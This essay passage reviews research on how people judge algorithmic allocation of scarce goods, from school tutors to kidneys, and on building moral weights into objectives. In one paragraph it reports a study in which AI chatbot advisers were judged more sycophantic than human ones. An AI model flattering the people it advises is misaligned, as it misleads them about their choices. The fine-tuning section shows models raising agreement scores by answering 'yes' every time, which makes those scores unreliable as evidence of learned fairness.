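The results look contradictory. In *Resource Allocation by Algorithms* (2026), a study in the journal *AI & Society*, more than 1,400 participants preferred almost any other way of sharing out goods to an algorithm. In another experiment, over 60% of people's choices were for an algorithm rather than a person to divide their own earnings. But studies of this kind ask at least four different questions:

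- Who should decide?
- Was the result fair?
- May I hand over a decision that is mine to make?
- Do I understand the process?

People can want a machine to make a decision and still think the decision is unfair. For example, a mother might want a computer to allocate school places because it has no favourites, but think it treated her daughter unfairly.

### Who people want to decide

*Resource Allocation by Algorithms* compared five ways of allocating five goods, so the algorithm was judged against more than a single human expert. The algorithm's disadvantage was smaller when the good could save a life. This is surprising because Spiwoks and colleagues found in another experiment that algorithm aversion becomes more common as the consequences of a decision become more serious. That experiment, however, used tasks that an expert or an algorithm can get right or wrong, rather than the division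 of a good between people. Perhaps people mind less how a life-saving good is allocated if they think a method will save more lives, but neither result establishes this.

Large surveys also find that people prefer human decision-makers. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved a serious risk. A strong majority in every country wanted a human to decide.

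People object to allocation by algorithms partly because of how they think algorithms decide. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that people expect an algorithm to maximise some measured outcome more than they expect a human to. People consider this a bad way to make moral trade-offs, so they disapprove of algorithms making them. They also objected to human employees whose employer had trained them to maximise outcomes. Boris's family might have started with a similar complaint about instrumental reasoning, which would also apply to a human who reasoned that way.

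In experiments on sharing out scarce resources, participants valued impartiality and thought AI more capable of it than humans, yet they still preferred a human to decide. When the researchers drew attention to possible human bias, participants preferred AI instead. So people who say they want a human to decide may usually be picturing a fair-minded one.

A survey of American parents shows how much people's judgement of an algorithm depends on the alternative. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) described a school district that could not afford a tutor for every student who needed one. The district was considering an algorithm that predicted which students would have to repeat ninth grade. Each of the 4,378 parents compared it with one of four existing methods: a counsellor's judgement, requests from parents, a simple rule, or a lottery weighted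 towards students in need. All the methods took account of family finances and academic performance.

Most parents thought the algorithm was fairer, whichever method they compared it with. The majority was 81% when the alternative was a lottery and between 54% and 61% for the other three methods. The parents' written explanations suggest why the lottery did worst. Nearly all wanted tutors to go to the students with the greatest need, and several pointed out that a lottery could give a tutor to a student who didn't need one.

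Parents disagreed about whether the district should rely on impersonal information. One praised the algorithm because it "doesn't care who the student is". Another complained that it "doesn't SEE what's going on", whereas a counsellor knows the families. Opinions differed more by education and politics than by race. Among parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm was fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40% of those who had at most finished high school. So did 62% of liberals and 32% of conservatives.

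Johnson and Zhang had expected less educated parents to distrust parents' requests, because earlier research found that schools respond more readily to advantaged families. The less educated parents may not have known this, or may have valued having a say even if others use theirs more effectively.

The school algorithm may also have avoided the objection that Dietvorst and Bartels identified. Nearly every parent endorsed its stated purpose of finding students in need, and the algorithm did not give up one student's claim for a larger total benefit. No one has tested whether this explains the difference between these parents and the participants in *Resource Allocation by Algorithms*.

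### Choosing a decider and rating the decision

Survey respondents answer questions about other people's tutors or treatments, but participants in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) chose who would redistribute money they had earned themselves. The participants, nearly all students, collected tokens in three tasks. A coin toss rewarded luck, counting zeros in a grid rewarded effort, and a puzzle from an intelligence test rewarded talent. Each participant was then paired with another, saw what both had earned, and chose either a human or an algorithm to redistribute the tokens. If the two disagreed, one person's choice was applied at random. Participants did this six times with different partners.

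The human decider was a stranger who received a fixed payment and was told to make a fair decision. The algorithm copied the judgements of 506 people whom the researchers had surveyed earlier, rather than trying to maximise a total. For example, when one player had 100 tokens from effort and the other had none, 76.48% of those people had left the tokens alone and 21.94% had split them equally, so the algorithm chose these options with those probabilities.

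Participants in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. To test whether they were trying to avoid bias, the researchers had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings, because even a trivial shared preference can lead people to favour each other. The algorithm was equally popular among participants who knew which painting the human decider preferred and those who didn't. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which a reminder of human bias changed people's preference. Taste in paintings may pose too small a risk of bias to matter, and most participants already wanted the algorithm without that risk.

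After learning what happened to their tokens, participants rated the fairness of each decision on a seven-point scale. They rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's, even after the researchers allowed for how the tokens were divided. The evidence for this gap is weak. In other versions of the analysis, it shrank to about an eighth of a point and could have been due to chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) reported that participants judged the decisions equally fair but were less satisfied with the algorithm's.

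Inconsistency did far more damage. Suppose Ana won the coin toss and counted more zeros than Ben. Someone who thinks people should keep what they work for but not what they win by luck would split the coin-toss tokens and let Ana keep those she earned by counting. A strict egalitarian would split both. No familiar principle supports splitting what Ana earned by effort and letting her keep what she won by luck. The algorithm could produce that result because it drew its answer for each task separately.

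About 13% of the algorithm's decisions fitted no single principle, compared with 3% of the human ones, and such decisions scored about 1.4 points lower for fairness whoever made them. This ten-point difference therefore lowered the algorithm's average fairness rating by about 0.14 points (0.10 × 1.4), on top of any penalty for being an algorithm. But participants didn't reliably give lower ratings to decisions that differed from their own idea of a fair division if those decisions followed a recognisable principle throughout.

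So people can prefer an algorithm in advance and then be disappointed by what it does. This algorithm also had a fault that a programmer could easily fix by making it draw one principle and apply it to all three tasks.

### When the same decision gets a different verdict

People sometimes judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same act. In experiments published in 2025, the Finnish researcher Michael Laakasuo and colleagues asked participants to judge decisions about whether to keep a patient on life support. Participants found it less acceptable for a machine to end the treatment than for a doctor to do so. They made no such distinction when the decision was to continue treatment, or when a conscious patient had asked to die. They seem to have objected to a machine ending a life without the patient's request, not to machines in medicine generally.

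By contrast, Dolan (2026), in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*, reports research in which people felt less outrage when an AI system discriminated against minority applicants by refusing them loans than when a person did, even though the applicants were no better off.

Both results could be explained by what César Hidalgo and colleagues concluded in 2021 after comparing reactions to humans and machines across many scenarios: people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by their outcomes. A doctor who ends treatment may have acted out of compassion, which counts in the doctor's favour, but a machine can't act out of compassion. A loan officer who turns away minority applicants appears prejudiced, but people may not attribute prejudice to software. The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in what was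 at stake and in what participants had to rate. Outrage in particular is a poor measure of fairness, because someone can think two refusals equally unjust and be angrier about one of them.

When people are treated unfairly, they don't always go easier on a machine than on a human. The 19 ultimatum-game players in Sanfey and colleagues' study did, but *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in experiments with more than 6,000 participants, people gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. An algorithm can't feel the loss, so punishing it can't have made it suffer. The participants may have wanted to protest, or may have reacted to unfairness out of habit.

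In routine work, people can find a machine fairer than a human. Chugunova and Luhan's 2022 paper describes an experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where either a computer terminal or a human manager gave workers lists of items to collect. Workers who got their lists from the computer thought the process fairer and picked items almost 20% more efficiently. Nobody's life or livelihood depended on who got which list, and workers could easily have suspected a manager of giving friends the lighter ones.

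### Handing over one's own decision

Most participants in the studies described so far were observers or people affected by the decision. In experiments with 5,639 participants, people who had to make a real moral decision themselves delegated it to AI more readily than to another person.

This differs from what earlier work would suggest. In 2018, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl reported that people preferred to entrust a task affecting someone else to a human rather than an algorithm, and that they punished others who chose the algorithm. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, which may explain part of the difference. People also have reasons to choose a machine that have little to do with trusting its judgement. Giving another person a hard moral choice reveals that you wanted to avoid it, and it burdens them in a way that it would not burden a machine.

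This result concerns whether people would let a computer make their own decisions. An official who allocates kidneys can't use it to justify handing over hers, because she owes those decisions to the patients. Susienka's argument from dignity applies to such cases. A patient who would ask an AI system how much to give to charity might still object if his doctor let one decide whether he got a transplant. Researchers would have to ask the same people about both kinds of decision to find out.

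People seem comfortable taking advice from AI, which is a smaller step than delegating a decision to it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and more reasons for their recommendations. However, donations did not differ between the three groups. Favourable opinions of an adviser therefore don't show that people will divide their money as it recommends, and what people say in surveys about allocation may not match what they do.

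### Whether people understand the process

*Resource Allocation by Algorithms* reports that perceived opacity partly explained people's low opinion of algorithms. People find a process opaque when they can't tell how it turns facts about them into a decision. Opacity hardly matters to an investor whose fund beats the market every year, because he can check the returns without knowing how the software picks shares. A patient who doesn't get a kidney has no comparable measure to check, because people disagree about what the best allocation would be. He can judge whether the decision was justified only by looking at the reasons for it.

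Human deciders are opaque too. Chugunova and Luhan told participants little about how the algorithm worked, but the participants knew just as little about how the human stranger would reason. They did know that the algorithm followed several hundred people's judgements about what was fair. This may have reassured them more than a technical description, though every version of the experiment included that information.

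Learning more about a system can also turn people against it. In Johnson and Zhang's survey, 63% of parents first said the algorithm was fairer than the alternative. The parents then read that it had no test scores or grades from students' previous districts, so it wrongly rated students who had moved around a lot as having little need and never recommended a tutor for them. Many of these students came from poorer families. After reading this, 43% of parents recommended using the algorithm.

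Among the parents who had first favoured the algorithm, those with household incomes under $30,000, who were closest to the harm, were about eight percentage points more likely to turn against it than those with incomes over $100,000. But the parents read nothing about the faults of counsellors, rules or lotteries, so the survey doesn't show how they would have compared the methods with full information about each.

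In the research on loans, information had the opposite effect. People became more forgiving when they learned how the AI system had picked up its bias from historical data. The explanation made the refusals easier to understand but gave the applicants no reason to accept them. A bank that wanted fewer complaints could publish such an explanation and keep refusing the same people, but this would not meet Gabriel's demand for reasons that citizens could accept.

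### Moral reasons, unfamiliarity and majority opinion

Algorithm aversion could be a response to a good moral reason, such as the lack of an explanation that patients are owed, or it could be the unease people feel about anything new. Both can produce the same rating on a questionnaire. But unease about novelty should fade as people gain experience with the system, while people who object to the lack of an explanation should keep objecting until someone gives them one.

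Some evidence suggests that aversion to algorithms is not fixed. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people felt more positively about ethical advice from AI once they had seen how good it could be. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they think algorithms are less able from people who dislike choosing an algorithm regardless of its ability. Her participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a person or an algorithm had written them, and did not systematically favour the human answers. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, found that consumers were often willing to have an algorithm decide about them, and that their preferences depended on cost, speed and accuracy.

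These results count against a general dislike of machines. They are less informative about the moral objection, because they concern good advice, correct answers and quick service, while a patient refused a kidney may complain that nobody has justified the refusal. A better experiment would give everyone repeated experience of an allocation system, with one group receiving no reasons for its decisions, another receiving good reasons and a third receiving bad ones. If bad reasons also satisfied people, their approval would not show that the system had met a real demand for justification.

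Some of the evidence is also dated. Johnson and Zhang surveyed the parents in their study in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and more than a billion people now use AI. Attitudes may have shifted considerably since then if unfamiliarity caused much of the aversion, but they may not have if the cause was a belief that people owe it to one another to make certain decisions themselves.

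Even if we could measure majority opinion perfectly, it would not settle which method is fair. Lotteries are a useful test because philosophers have defended them in detail and the public dislikes them. A survey of 15,380 people in 14 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic found low support for allocating scarce medical resources by lottery, and respondents in every country preferred an expert committee for vaccines. This doesn't refute Broome, whose argument for a lottery is strongest when people have equal claims. The parents who rejected a lottery were thinking of students with very different needs, which was a good reason in that case but has little bearing on Clara and Omar.

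Approval doesn't prove that an algorithm is fair, either. Suppose 90% of the clinic's patients speak the local language and approve of an algorithm that works badly for the other 10%. They may approve only because they have never experienced the fault. The wealthier parents who stuck with the school algorithm after learning about its bias were in a similar position, since it was unlikely to miss their own children.

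Public opinion has more authority over who should decide. Citizens can reasonably vote to keep transplant decisions with doctors even if a program would make fewer mistakes, or to use the program because they distrust the doctors. Either way, Boris could still argue that the decision was unfair to him.

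## Writing moral judgements into the objective

Boris's family may persuade the clinic that six years of waiting should count, but someone still has to decide how much weight the formula gives it. A designer can limit what the optimiser may do, estimate weights from people's choices, or train a language model on those choices. The designer can also leave part of the decision out of the formula.

### Guaranteeing everyone a minimum

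A clinic can keep total benefit as its objective and add a floor, a minimum that every patient must receive. The designer supplies the floor and an estimate of how much therapy benefits each patient. The optimiser then finds the division with the largest total benefit among those that meet the floor.

Suppose the clinic has 100 hours of therapy. Each hour brings Ana 3 units of benefit, Ben 1 unit and a third patient, Rosa, a quarter of a unit, and this time the returns don't diminish.

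| Minimum benefit for each patient | Hours (Ana / Ben / Rosa) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 / 0 | 300 |
| 5 units | 75 / 5 / 20 | 235 |
| 10 units | 50 / 10 / 40 | 170 |
| 18.75 units | 6.25 / 18.75 / 75 | 56.25 |
| 20 units | No division is possible | None |

Raising the floor by one unit lowers the total benefit by 13 units. Rosa accounts for most of this loss because she needs four hours to gain one unit, and Ana would have gained 12 units from those hours. Protecting Rosa therefore lowers the total by 11 units for each unit she gains, while protecting Ben lowers it by only 2. An official who sees these figures can decide whether the protection is worth the loss.

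The highest possible floor, 18.75 units, produces the maximin division. No division can meet a higher floor, so the optimiser finds no solution. A floor that could be met last year can become impossible to meet when more patients arrive or a therapist leaves.

With a floor, the clinic also treats gains below the line very differently from gains above it. If the floor is 10, the clinic gives up 11 units of total benefit to raise Rosa from 9 units to 10, but nothing to raise her from 10 to 11. What the floor guarantees also matters. Guaranteeing everyone 10 hours instead of 10 units would keep the total at 252.5, but Rosa would get only 2.5 units.

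### Estimating weights from people's choices

A constraint can instead require the highest total and let other considerations decide between the options that reach it. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Most exchanges already give each possible transplant a weight, which a committee often sets ad hoc without making its method clear. Freedman and colleagues tested a way to base the weights on public judgements, but didn't recommend using their results on real patients.

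The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients an allocation policy should and shouldn't consider. Age was the most popular fact to include, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the survey had given age as an example. Habits that affect health came second and general health third. Another 289 people then chose between every pair of eight imaginary patients, who differed in age, drinking and general health. Language models were later given the same choices.

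To turn these choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient i a score pᵢ and treats every choice as a contest:

chance that a person chooses i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

They illustrate it with three patients and 100 people judging each pair. Suppose 63 people choose the first patient over the second, 72 choose the first over the third, and 58 choose the second over the third. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40. These predict 64, 71 and 59 choices, which is close, but no scores can match all three counts exactly.

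In the real survey, the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1.00. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

A score of 0.24 for the second patient means that about 81% of people would choose the first, since 1/(1 + 0.24) is about 0.81. It doesn't mean that people thought the second patient's life was worth a quarter of the first's. If everyone preferred the same patient only slightly, the gap between the scores would still be enormous.

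Freedman and colleagues also hadn't asked whether people would save two patients of one kind or three of another, so they used the weights only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then runs again with that number as a minimum and chooses the set of patients with the highest total weight.

Even breaking ties made a large difference to some patients. In simulations of five years of matching, both the original program and the new one matched about 62% of patients. The original program gave all eight kinds of patient about the same chance, but the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. Most of the change affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order made almost no difference, so the program needed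 only the order of people's preferences. A program that could sacrifice transplants to help preferred patients would also need the strength of those preferences.

### Undecided people and changing answers

A survey that makes people choose will produce weights even if many of them have no preference. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gave two groups the same 15 choices between kidney patients. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of its 930 answers.

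The more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes when people had to choose. When people could flip a coin instead, that patient received 89% if the researchers ignored the flips and 77% if they counted each flip as half a vote for each patient. If people flipped a coin only when the patients seemed equally deserving, both methods should have given the same result as forcing a choice. People may also flip a coin because both patients have a strong case, or because each is better in a different way. A designer who doesn't know the reason can't tell how the flips should affect the weights.

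People also change their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about which patient should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Answers hardly changed when almost everyone agreed. When opinion was divided, which is when a clinic would most want guidance, people departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time.

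Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar changes among 404 people. To test how these changes affected prediction, they trained a separate model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning both changed a lot than for people who were stable in both.

Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a designer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Their choices alone can't show which happened. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which some people, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count.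 A designer who treats every change as random error would average a view that someone had thought through with one they had given up.

### Fine-tuning language models on human choices

Developers can fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on examples of the answers they want. The examples in this case are cases that people have judged, and the result is a model that judges new cases without anyone having written down a weight. Two studies that had found differences between models and people tried to reduce them this way:

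| | Dickerson and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which patient should get the kidney? | Is my share acceptable, or would I swap it? |
| Human answers used for training | 3,960 | 1,190 |
| Human answers used for testing | 1,320 | 310 |
| Largest improvement in agreement | 58% to 77% (Qwen-3-14B) | 46% to 73% (Phi-4) |
| Other models | Three improved by 15 to 17 points | Gemma-3-27B fell from 56% to 50% |
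| Simpler method | Decision tree: 78% | Commonest human answer to each question: 81% |

Phi-4 improved the most, but it had learned very little about fairness. When asked whether a share was acceptable and shown everyone's items, the fine-tuned model answered yes every time. This raised its agreement with people because most of them had also answered yes. Gemma-3-27B had the same scores as Phi-4 on these questions after fine-tuning, so it probably also answered yes every time. On the questions about swapping, Gemma-3-27B's agreement with people fell by more than 40 percentage points.

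The kidney models learned more. They had chosen lighter drinkers less often than people did, and fine-tuning brought them closer to the human rate. They also began to flip coins when they had the option, which they had never done before. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip one in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. With the coin available, the best model agreed with people only 66% of the time.

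Both studies measured how often a model gave the same answer as a particular person, and this measure rewards copying the majority. Suppose 70% of people would give a kidney to Ana and 30% to Boris. A model that always chooses Ana agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A model that reproduces the disagreement by choosing Ana 70% of the time agrees only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A developer who picks the model with the highest agreement will therefore pick the one that always chooses Ana, and its answers will not show that 30% of people would choose Boris.

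Han and colleagues blame their poor results on the small amount of data. The kidney study had more than three times as many training examples, but its task was also easier. Each patient had only three characteristics, while Han and colleagues' task involved the values of ten items. Nobody has varied the amount of data and the difficulty of the task separately.

Even in the kidney study, the best language model did no better than a decision tree, which sorts cases using a series of simple questions. An official can read a small decision tree and object to one of its questions, which is much harder to do with a language model. Pooling people's answers can also make a model worse at predicting individual choices. When Keswani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an old language model, on everyone's choices together, it did worse than the models they had trained on each person separately.

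### Leaving part of the decision to people or chance

A clinic can also have its program rank the patients and ask a doctor to make the final decision, which gives the patients someone who takes responsibility for it. The doctor can add facts that the program lacks, but may just accept its ranking, as the hospital doctors who reviewed the care-management program mostly did. The clinic could have the doctor review only the cases that people disagree about. But people most often change their answers in those cases, so a doctor who saw Ana and Boris again next week might choose differently.

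For patients whose scores fall within a set margin of each other, the program could hold a lottery instead. As with the Swiss research grants, anyone just outside the margin would have no chance. The coin flips in McElfresh and colleagues' survey also suggest that people sometimes want a lottery between patients who are clearly different, and a margin based on scores alone would miss those cases.

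The people affected could also choose the criterion everyone uses to judge the system. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested whether guidance changes that choice. They asked 109 science and engineering students to imagine an employment agency that used predictions to allocate job coaching. The agency gave coaching to 88% of white job seekers and 67% of Black job seekers. The students had to choose one of four ways to compare how the agency had treated the two groups.

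Half the students simply picked a criterion. The others first decided who benefits from coaching: everyone who receives it, only those who then find a job, or everyone whose result the program predicts correctly. They then decided whether all job seekers deserve the same average benefit, or whether to compare only those who could find a job after coaching, because coaching the others might waste money. Together, their two answers determined the criterion. The paper's figures imply these choices:

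| What to compare between the groups | Without guidance (54 students) | With guidance (55 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with correct predictions | 19 | 6 |
| Share given a place | 14 | 8 |
| Share given a place, among those who could find a job after coaching | 17 | 31 |
| Share given a place who then found a job | 4 | 10 |

The guidance clearly changed what students chose, but perhaps not by making them think harder about benefit and desert. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to the third criterion, so random answers would have led half the students there, close to the actual 56%. Kandul and colleagues emphasise the increase for the last criterion, which was six students.

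The guidance didn't change how fair the students thought the allocation was, but their ratings differed according to the criterion they had chosen. Students who compared correct predictions saw a gap of only 5 percentage points between the groups, and rated the allocation 4.2 out of 7 on average. Those who compared the share who got a place and then a job saw a gap of 23 points and rated the same allocation 2.5. Students chose their own criteria, so their existing opinions may explain part of this difference. Still, Kandul and colleagues warn that someone could design guidance to steer people's judgements. An agency that wanted approval could direct people to the criterion with the smallest gap. None of the students was applying for coaching, and job seekers might have chosen differently.

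### Values that may not fit on one scale

All these methods except review by a person eventually reduce a case to scores or a rule. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some choices can't be represented this way, however good the data. He relies on an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang, which runs as follows when applied to the kidney:

1. A committee that knows all the facts judges that giving the kidney to Ana is neither better nor worse than giving it to Boris.
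2. If Ana would live slightly longer after the operation than the committee had thought, giving it to her would be better than it was before.
3. The committee still doesn't think it is better than giving the kidney to Boris.
4. If the original options had been equally good, the small improvement would have made Ana the better choice.
5. The original options were therefore not equally good either.

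Chang says such options are "on a par". An objective function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The lack of a common unit for years of life and years of waiting is only part of the problem, since people can often rank things without one. Goodman thinks rival ideas of fairness can also be on a par. People then have to commit to one before a computer can apply it.

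One reply is that the committee has to give the kidney to somebody, so it makes a trade-off whether or not it writes one down. Let w be the number of years of life that a year of waiting is worth. If the committee takes the years of life each patient can expect to gain and adds w for each year the patient has waited, Ana scores 12 + w and Boris scores 9 + 6w, so Ana is ahead if w is less than 0.6. If the committee chooses Ana, it acts as if a year of waiting were worth no more than 0.6 years of life. Boris's family can challenge that number only if the committee publishes it, and many kidney exchanges keep their weights hidden.

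The reply correctly describes what the committee does, but we can learn little about the committee's values from a single decision. If the options are on a par, the committee could choose Ana today and Boris in an identical case tomorrow without making a mistake either time. No value of w would produce both decisions unless the scores were tied. This makes it hard to infer the correct weight from people's choices. The coin flips between unequal patients are to be expected if some options are on a par, but people may also flip coins because they are reluctant to take responsibility.

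The committee can still adopt a weight despite this objection. Patients have good reason to want similar cases treated alike, and the committee could set w at 0.5 for that purpose without believing that 0.5 is the true value of a year of waiting. Goodman can accept this because people have made the commitment and the computer only applies it.

The committee could also use a range of weights. Suppose it thinks any value of w from 0.4 to 0.8 is defensible. Ana scores 1 point more than Boris when w is 0.4 and 1 point less when w is 0.8, so the range doesn't decide between them. If Ana would gain another half-year of life, she would be 1.5 points ahead at 0.4 but still 0.5 behind at 0.8. Her case would have improved without becoming better than Boris's, which is the pattern in Chang's argument.

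A program could decide the cases in which every weight in the range favours the same patient and send the rest to a lottery or a doctor. A defender of Chang could object that a set of numerical rankings still misdescribes options that are on a par. The committee would also have to justify where the range begins and ends. If the range ended at 0.55, Ana would win outright, and Boris's family could ask why a weight of 0.65 was indefensible.
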